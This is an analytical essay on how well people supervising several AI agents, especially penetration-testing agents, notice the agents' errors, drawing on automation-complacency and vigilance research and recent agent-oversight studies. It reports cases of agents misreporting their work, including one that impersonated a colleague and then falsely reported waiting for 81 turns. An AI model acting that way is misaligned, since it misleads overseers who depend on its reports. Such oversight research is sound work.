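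Crandall and Cummings also estimated how often operators helped the robot that most needed it. Operators did so less often as the teams grew, even though the display marked robots that had reached their goal or were running out of time. This is the experiment's closest measure of supervision quality, and it worsened over a range of team sizes in which the number of objects collected was still rising.

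### Missiles and drones

Operators can handle more machines when each one needs very little from them. Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 42 US Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles that could change target in flight. The missiles flew themselves. Cummings describes the operator's main job as following their progress on a map and redirecting them when the combat situation changed. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the overall situation.

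The experiment also suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The fan-out formula assumes they are busy all the time. With a limit of 70 per cent, the tester who could direct five agents can direct 3.5, and the one who also checks the agents' findings can direct 1.6.

These numbers are uncertain. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 University of Virginia students the same three loads, with and without a decision aid. The aid was useful, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

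How many agents one person seems able to handle also depends on what is measured. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek had people direct 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions that search for their own targets. The share of targets hit stayed the same, but efficiency in acquiring targets fell as the number of munitions rose. Judged by hits alone, 16 would have seemed as easy to direct as 4.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared studies of one person controlling several vehicles and found limits ranging from one vehicle to twelve. It divides control into three layers, which are keeping the vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission. Every study automated the first. The limit was around four or five vehicles where the automation gave some help with navigation and proposed plans for the operator to approve.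 It reached eight to twelve only where the vehicles could navigate without waiting for approval.

The higher range does not suit security agents, even though they also find their own way. Navigation in a penetration test means deciding which machine to try next, and a wrong choice can take the agent outside the scope. The tester is answerable for every machine along the route, whereas a missile operator can leave the route to the missile because only the target matters much.

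The review has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. All the studies used simulators, and most relied on an expert's opinion that the operators were coping. In one study that set the limit at four vehicles, the operators had grown used to accepting the automation's "usually correct proposals" and attacked more things that weren't targets. This looks like automation complacency, and the limit of four doesn't reflect it. In a model the reviewers discuss that penalizes missed targets and delays, performance is best with two to four vehicles and declines markedly beyond about five.

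### What counts as supervising

Much of the variation comes from the job researchers gave the operator. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) gave experienced Israeli military operators different jobs in the same simulated control room, which makes the effect of the job unusually clear.

The first job was to monitor readings of the drones' health, such as engine data and communications. Five operators began with five drones each and a paper checklist. They needed five minutes to check one drone's readings and found the work exhausting within an hour. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. With this display, operators spotted most faults in about five seconds and could watch about 15 drones. They began to feel they were losing control when the 17th arrived.

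Operators found it much easier to notice a fault than to explain it. They took 13 minutes on average to find the source. After the researchers added graphs of each reading over time, operators found it in under five minutes in nearly all cases, but they then managed only about ten drones because diagnosis took more of their attention.

The number of drones one person could handle fell again when operators had to carry out tasks with them. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the exercise ended. With better tools and a simpler task, one person could run three drones but missed 3 per cent of the vehicles leaving a building, compared with 1 per cent for a team of three people sharing the same drones. Single operators with four drones felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

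So for the same profession, in the same laboratory, the limit was 15 when people only had to notice a warning light, ten when they had to find out what was wrong, and three when they had to interpret what a camera showed. The groups were small and the exercises often lasted only a few minutes, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the order of the three tasks is more convincing. Reading an agent's log to decide whether an exploit was real and permitted is closer to interpreting a video feed than to watching a warning light. A company that advertises one tester for 15 agents may mean only that the tester can notice when an agent raises an alert.

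### Developers with several coding agents

Software developers already run several AI agents at once. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their own organisation at Microsoft who do this regularly. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight of them usually ran three. The most anyone had run was eight, except for one person who used a cloud service to give small, separate jobs to 20 agents.

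The developers' difficulties match the terms of the formula. They would return to a session and find that it had been waiting for an answer, which is unnoticed waiting time. By the time one developer returned to the first agent, they had forgotten what they had told it. Several had their agents keep written logs, and one of these developers read the logs instead of the code.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished, stalled or asked a question. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per project to get through six programming jobs.

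| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent needs attention (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The tool raised the rate of completed jobs by 63 per cent and the peak number of agents by about one. Most of the developers had little experience with parallel agents, so practised ones might gain less. Eight of the 16 finished every job without the tool, so they had little room to improve except in speed.

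Developers felt more in control with the dashboard and more often felt that stepping in had put an agent back on course, but neither gain was statistically significant. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. The same 16 reported a very clear improvement in noticing when an agent needed them, so the dashboard evidently helped much more with knowing when to step in than with knowing what to do next. When asked whether the dashboard made the agents' work easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four preferred the dashboard and three preferred working without it.

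Nobody in the experiment had to review the code. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes developers had marked as complete, but did not measure how well the developers had verified or understood it. The 63 per cent figure therefore belongs with the "direction only" row of the earlier table. A penetration tester can't skip this checking, and the experiment gives no reason to think the dashboard would speed it up.

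A dashboard for tracking agents might sometimes slow supervisors down. Some developers said that keeping track of their agents themselves had helped them remember what each one was doing, and that with the dashboard they thought less hard and asked fewer questions. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". If that is common, a dashboard can save a minute on every routine check but add many more when an agent goes wrong and the supervisor has to reconstruct its work from the beginning.

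### Busy agents and correct ones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood proposed measuring fan-out directly by giving an operator more robots than they can use and counting how many are active on average. Crandall and Cummings object that this counts any active robot, whether or not it is "gainfully employed". The formula has a milder version of the same problem. It requires the robot's work to be acceptable, but an observer can usually see only how well the robot seems to be doing at the moment. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot closing in on its target at high speed but about to enter a dead end.

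An unattended robot will eventually be stopped by a wall, but an AI agent may meet nothing that stops it. Its behaviour may also change after somebody has measured its neglect time, which is how long it can work reliably without attention. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. A security team that found its agents reliable for 20 minutes in March can't assume the same in April, when the agents carry a month of notes about other clients' networks.

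Fan-out can therefore suggest a value for n, the number of agents per supervisor, but it does not include the detection rate, d(n). A supervisor may keep five agents busy all day and notice none of their errors. When ARTEMIS mistook a returned login page for a successful login, it had not stalled or asked for help, so a dashboard would have shown it as busy and then as finished.

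## Why do people watching automation miss its failures?

Psychologists have studied how people monitor machines since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens, cockpits and control rooms, and have found several separate reasons why people miss errors. Each reason suggests how the share of errors caught might change as one person supervises more agents. But the classic experiments used gauges and clock hands, so applying their results to a penetration tester supervising twelve agents is an inference.

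### Automation complacency

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, both by hand. For the third task, a computer watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. These faults occurred 16 times every ten minutes. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

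For one group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of the 16 for some participants and nine of the 16 for others. For the other group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups began by catching about the same share of the faults the computer missed. From the second block onwards, the group with the changeable computer caught significantly more of them, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80 per cent. The group with the steady computer continued to catch few. In the last 20 minutes the computer stopped catching any faults, and although the group with the steady computer then improved, they never caught up with the other group.

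The experiment found no significant difference in how careless people became between those whose computer caught 14 faults and those whose computer caught nine, although the subgroups were small and a modest effect of reliability could have gone undetected. A steady record seems to have dulled people's attention whether or not it was good. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that steadiness would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's work, which suggests that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and that each similar encounter reinforces that view.

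*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 participants in total. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was steady. The problem appeared only when they also had to track a target and pump fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not remove it.

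A tester who only watches one agent is in roughly the position of the people who had only gauges to watch. Once there is a second agent, each one distracts from the other. Detection should therefore get worse as agents are added, but the experiments don't show how quickly, because participants had either one task or three. The competing tasks also differed from watching more agents. A joystick needs constant correction, while an agent's log can wait a few minutes. That may make it easier to share attention between agents, or just easier to put off reading the logs.

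### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing more contacts the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face whose single hand moved one step a second. Volunteers had to press a key whenever the hand jumped two steps, which it did occasionally. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four over the rest of a two-hour watch. Rest and stimulation reduced the decline. Later researchers found the same decline in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and cyber intrusion detection, which is the closest of these to a penetration tester's work.

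People can miss more signals over time because they become less able to tell a signal from the background, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Parasuraman showed in 1979 that the ability to tell signals from the background declines when events come quickly and the watcher has to hold something in memory to judge them. Otherwise, people miss more signals mostly because they grow more reluctant to respond.

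It is unclear whether adding agents helps or hurts a supervisor's monitoring. Watching twelve agents is less monotonous than watching one, which might help. But their logs scroll faster, and judging any line means remembering which client, machine and password it concerns. Under these conditions, people lose the ability to see the signal at all, and telling them to speak up more readily would not restore it. Molloy and Parasuraman later found that people monitor automation poorly even when it fails only once, and that other tasks make this worse. A single failure is realistic in penetration testing, where an agent may behave well for weeks before it leaves its scope.

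### Rare failures

People also miss things because those things rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. They varied how often a tool was present. The last column below applies the searchers' miss rates to 1,000 pictures.

| Pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
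|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 35 |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 3 |

When tools were rare, people missed a much larger share of them but fewer in total. The same should hold for agents' failures. A more reliable agent makes its supervisor worse at catching each failure, which offsets some of the gain in reliability, though in these figures not all of it.

Serious failures probably make up far fewer than one in 100 of an agent's actions. If an agent takes 500 actions in a shift and fails seriously once in 50 shifts, one action in 25,000 is a serious failure. Adding agents does not change that proportion, but it leaves the supervisor less time to check each action. A supervisor who expects to find nothing may already be inclined to stop looking early.

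Later experiments have qualified the finding. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that people made far fewer of these errors when they could take back their last answer. Many had pressed "no" out of habit and realised a moment later that they had seen the target. Wolfe's group then found that, in more realistic baggage images, people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. A short delay before the agent acts might therefore help a supervisor who clicks "approve" by reflex, but it would not help one who never saw the problem.

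### Losing track of the work

Situation awareness is knowing what state a system is in, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Those with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for their low awareness was that automation had turned them from active participants into passive ones. Someone who only watches a program choose the next step can get by without the understanding they would need to choose it themselves.

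A supervisor who has lost situation awareness may look straight at a problem and not recognise it, whereas a complacent one doesn't look. For example, a login to a customer database is alarming only to someone who remembers that the database belongs to a different company. A tester who divides an hour evenly among three agents can follow a third of each agent's work. With twelve agents, the share drops to a twelfth, and the tester has to reconstruct the rest from notes.

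Automation does not always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people's awareness was higher when the computer selected among the available options. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, while others did not. These differences may depend partly on how people use the attention that automation frees. A driver can use it to watch the traffic or to read a message. A company that gives a tester more agents commits that attention to supervising the additional agents.

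### Losing the skill

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator's remaining job is to take over when something abnormal happens, which is when the work is hardest, but the operator's skills have weakened because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge based this argument on reasoning about process control and on earlier research, not on a new experiment. Decades later, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* credited the paper with anticipating concerns that had since led to accidents.

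People don't lose their skill at a task after a few minutes of automation. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the computer for ten and then take it back, four times over. They found no significant drop in performance after people took over again. Bainbridge's concern is about skills fading over months or years, which short laboratory sessions can't test.

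Penetration testers' skills probably depend less on how many agents they supervise than on whether they still do any testing themselves. Someone who supervises three agents all day may get no more practice at breaking into systems than someone who supervises thirty. The lack of practice would show when an agent needs a hint, as ARTEMIS did in the university test. Today's supervisors can give such hints because they spent years testing by hand, but a junior tester who starts out as a supervisor may never learn how.

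### Better routine work, worse recovery

If people lose awareness and skill, automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them combined 18 experiments to test for the effect. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA" in the title), where a higher degree means that the system does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

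The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. For routine performance the average was 0.51, so more automation generally went with better results. For performance after the automation failed, which only nine experiments had measured, the average was −0.34. The contrast was sharper in the six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose what to do, where the averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure, although the second figure comes from at most a handful of studies. These averages measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed, because the researchers counted only whether each difference was statistically significant.

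AI agents choose their actions and carry them out, which puts them on the riskier side of that line. The experiments varied how much the automation did, not how many machines one person supervised, but in practice the two are linked. A tester can choose each major step for two agents, but with twelve, the tester has to let the agents choose or most of them will sit idle.

Researchers dispute whether the pattern holds for experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested non-students. One of the four found that more automation improved airline pilots' routine performance. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect.

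Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where licensed crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that crews' awareness rose with automation and that they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automated guidance itself disappears or is wrong. In the experiment, a valve failed to close while the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, and one would expect good guidance to help with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment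 might have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch at higher degrees of automation.

The point about the valve is the strongest of these for anyone supervising security agents, because the agent is the part that fails. The nuclear result therefore gives little reassurance about agents that leave their scope. But the laboratory evidence comes mostly from students with a few hours' practice at an unfamiliar task, and an experienced tester might do better. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for real work settings. Research on teams addresses more directly how crews compare with individuals.

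### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. Attention is limited, so a sensible person looks often at things that change quickly or break often and seldom at things that don't. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some of a reliable system's failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often than that.

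A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent every T hours and each check costs k. The agent fails on average λ times an hour, and a failure does c worth of harm for each hour it goes unnoticed. A failure begins halfway between two checks on average, so it runs for T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

k / T + λ × c × T / 2,

and it is lowest when

T = √(2k / (λ × c)).

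In an invented example, a check takes two minutes of a $60-an-hour tester's time, so k is $2, and the agent fails once in 50 hours. If a failure only wastes computing time and effort, at $100 an hour, the best interval between checks is about 1 hour 25 minutes. If the agent is damaging a client's systems at $10,000 an hour, the best interval is eight and a half minutes. If the developers make the agent four times as reliable, the tester should check half as often, and each failure will run twice as long before anyone notices. An observer who timed only the response to failures would think the tester had become careless, although the total harm had halved.

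A tester supervising several agents may not have time to check each one at the best interval. If each check takes two minutes and is due every eight and a half, the tester can cover four agents. With twelve, a full round takes 24 minutes even if the tester does nothing else, so a failure runs for 12 minutes on average instead of about four. The tester is already checking as fast as they can, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on complacency.

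The model also assumes that every check reveals any failure present. If the tester has lost track of the agent's work and recognises only half of the failures they look at, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. They ought to check more often to compensate, which the tester with twelve agents can't do. For some failures, no interval is short enough. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server in two seconds has done the harm before the next check, so only limits set beforehand or a pause for approval could prevent it.

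A supervisor also has to estimate the failure rate, λ, which is hard to do from experience. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an agent that has run for 100 hours without a failure could plausibly fail once every 33 hours. Supervisors also count hours with missed failures as hours of good work, which makes the agent look more reliable than it is. As a result, a supervisor who checks too rarely can wrongly conclude that they don't need to check more often.

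Moray and Inagaki's objection carries some weight against the 1992 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while also supervising the gauges. Faults disappeared after ten seconds, so participants had to check the gauges at least that often to catch them all. They could reasonably have let some go. But both groups got the same instructions, and the group with the changeable computer caught many more failures without doing significantly worse at the other two tasks. If extra checking interfered little with those tasks, the other group could have done it too.

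Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tested the objection by calculating the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind. According to their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored inefficiently. But these people became more efficient as the experiment went on, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Although they evidently could have checked better, it is much less certain that they had come to trust the computer too much.

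Even supervisors who know how often to check each agent may not do so. People watching a bank of dials come closer to the ideal pattern of checking when the fast-changing dials are in the middle than when they are at the edges. Supervisors could likewise check an agent more or less often because of where it appears on a dashboard. A security team could investigate this by recording when its testers open each agent's log. If an agent fails between two well-timed checks, the tester is not at fault. If the tester opened the log but missed the failure, more frequent checks might not have helped, and the team would do better to ask how much the tester still knew about that agent's work.

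## How well do people notice mistakes made by AI agents?

People who set out to check an agent's finished work notice roughly half of its hidden mistakes, but people approving commands in the middle of a job notice far fewer. These findings come from recent experiments in which researchers gave people faulty work or dangerous requests and counted how many they caught. In most of the experiments, each person had a single agent, so the results give an idea of how well people detect mistakes with one agent, but not how quickly detection falls as the number of agents grows.

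### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's code. For each person, it was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the tests didn't catch, in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting it.

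In one task, the agent had to calculate each member's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. The table shows how far they got with these defects in each round.

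| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

In each round, participants fixed one further defect without a targeted test, so they noticed about 32 of the 71, or 45 per cent. Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, people made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they had evidence of the error on their screen but didn't realise what it meant.

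People who missed a defect were usually confident in the solution, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed cases (79 per cent). Seeing their first-round results barely changed this confidence, although they caught many more defects afterwards. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Supervisors at work rarely get such feedback on the errors they miss.

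Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. The longer time includes making the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. But those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 per cent against 43), which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably show who was checking well, so an employer probably couldn't use them to tell which supervisors were paying attention.

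### Failures that wake people up

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. An obvious failure may make people more careful for a few minutes, until the next success reassures them. But those 11 cases came from only six people, who each got the tasks in the same order in both rounds. When the researchers compared defects before and after a visible failure, regardless of how many tasks came in between, the catch rate was about 40 per cent for both. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

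A supervisor who sees one of several agents crash might watch the others more closely, or the others' routine successes might restore the supervisor's trust before the next serious error. No experiment has tested whether seeing one agent fail makes people more alert to mistakes by the others.

### Programming skill and experience with agents

Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, probably because catching a defect depends on knowing what could go wrong in the code, devising a test for it and understanding the result. People can use agents every day without practising these skills, especially if they also ask the agents to do the checking. One participant, who had accepted the code once the tests passed, told Dissanayake and colleagues, "I understood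 the expected output but not all of the implementation".

The groups were very small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. The beginners fixed about two of 12 defects, three fewer than the intermediate group. Catch rates varied even more by task than by skill, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) points to the same conclusion with much more data, from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15 per cent of experts' sessions. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant could count as an expert on a bookkeeping script. The comparison is partly circular, though, because an AI model rated people's expertise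 from the transcripts and treated correcting Claude as one sign of it. A session with an error that nobody noticed could also count as a success.

For penetration testing, this suggests that a team can't replace a skilled tester with someone who is only good at running agents. Experts may also have more to check per instruction, because each expert prompt led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice prompt.

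### Three jobs at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to supervising several agents. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three jobs at once with an agent that operates a web browser: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

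In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people realised this, one because the software flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the basket held two.

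Nobody did the same jobs one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show how much the multitasking contributed to the errors. They do show how someone who returns to a finished job and finds a plausible answer can miss a small assumption.

The researchers then designed a new display that listed each job's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve other employees judged finished answers, half of them wrong, with the new display and with the original log. Those who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones.

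The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed, because one appeared beside each requirement the agent reported as completed in its log. In a security dashboard, a green tick beside "target in scope" could have the same effect if the agent had checked its own work.

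*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closest to measuring how well one person supervises a team of agents. In its three experiments, a person worked with a lead agent and several worker agents, and caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the worker agents' errors. These figures are hard to interpret because the lead agent caught 41 to 48 per cent of all errors, and the person may not have needed to catch an error that another agent had already caught. The researchers also counted errors by tracing corrections, which leaves out any that nobody caught. The division of labour is perhaps more informative. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

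### Reviewing instead of watching

At work, developers seldom watch their agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it ran. They relied on reviewing the result, and used several shortcuts to get through it:

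- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changed files for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Anyone who relied on passing tests would miss the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. Judging an agent's work by its plan is risky for a similar reason. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One of the developers said of a feature they had shipped in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

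One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Developers had also tried to make review easier by giving agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is a main reason the developers saw little need to watch the agents. Agents now take on much longer jobs than in mid-2025, so this is a weaker reason not to watch them.

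Other evidence suggests that selective checking is common and often deliberate. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people testing a viewer for agents' logs looked up particular steps to answer specific questions instead of following the whole log. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

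Developers catch many mistakes by agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's output. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code survived into the final version. But rejected code shows only what people disliked or found wrong, not how many errors remain in the code they kept.

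In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, one check worked better than skimming. For a task that involved classifying the leg movements of a walking fly, the lead researcher first plotted the positions of a left and a right leg. The researcher knew how flies walk, so it took only seconds to see whether the legs rose and fell in turn, as they should. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

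Even this check could miss an error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks normal. A penetration tester who skims a list of addresses to see whether they look like the client's could just as easily miss a one-digit mistake.

### Approving and interrupting

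According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

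Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving every action. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who use the product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The data also can't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

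Approval rates are also an unreliable measure of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. Most of the requests were probably safe, so careful users would have approved nearly all of them too. Users may also have rejected some plans because they changed their minds, rather than because they noticed a mistake.

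Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but most testers missed the command even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have approved requests more quickly from the start.

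The company published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own at risk. People guarding a client's network would presumably do better, but they would have to do far better for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

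### From one coding agent to many testing agents

No published study appears to have varied the number of agents per person and counted the errors each person missed. Long and colleagues studied developers who ran about three coding agents at once, but didn't count missed errors. Applying these results to penetration testing therefore requires judging how each difference between the studies and penetration testing would affect the results.

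Adding agents would probably lower detection, if only because the supervisor would have less time to check each one. Suppose every agent delivers one piece of work an hour, about as large as a task in *Looks Fine to Me*. People in that study took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect, and at that pace one person could check the work of five agents. They typically took 5.8 minutes when they missed it, and even at that pace an hour's work from 12 agents would take about 70 minutes to check.

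Longer jobs probably also make errors harder to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed agent runs. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. A supervisor who reads the whole record has a good chance of finding that evidence, but may see only the error's consequences if they read just the end.

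Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, so a supervisor checking its status would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague.

Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. A third of the outputs in *Looks Fine to Me* had silent defects, and half the answers in the display experiment were wrong. A tester may go weeks without seeing a serious failure, and people miss a larger share of things that are rare. This difference alone could make the experiments overstate how well testers notice errors.

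Other differences favour professional testers. They know more about their subject than most participants did, and skill seems to help. They also have more at stake, whereas one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The researchers chose defects that would pass the tests, but some of a security agent's errors are easy to expose, such as claiming a break-in without being able to produce a planted string. However, testers often work on systems they have never seen before, where even experts may have to accept an agent's claims without checking them.

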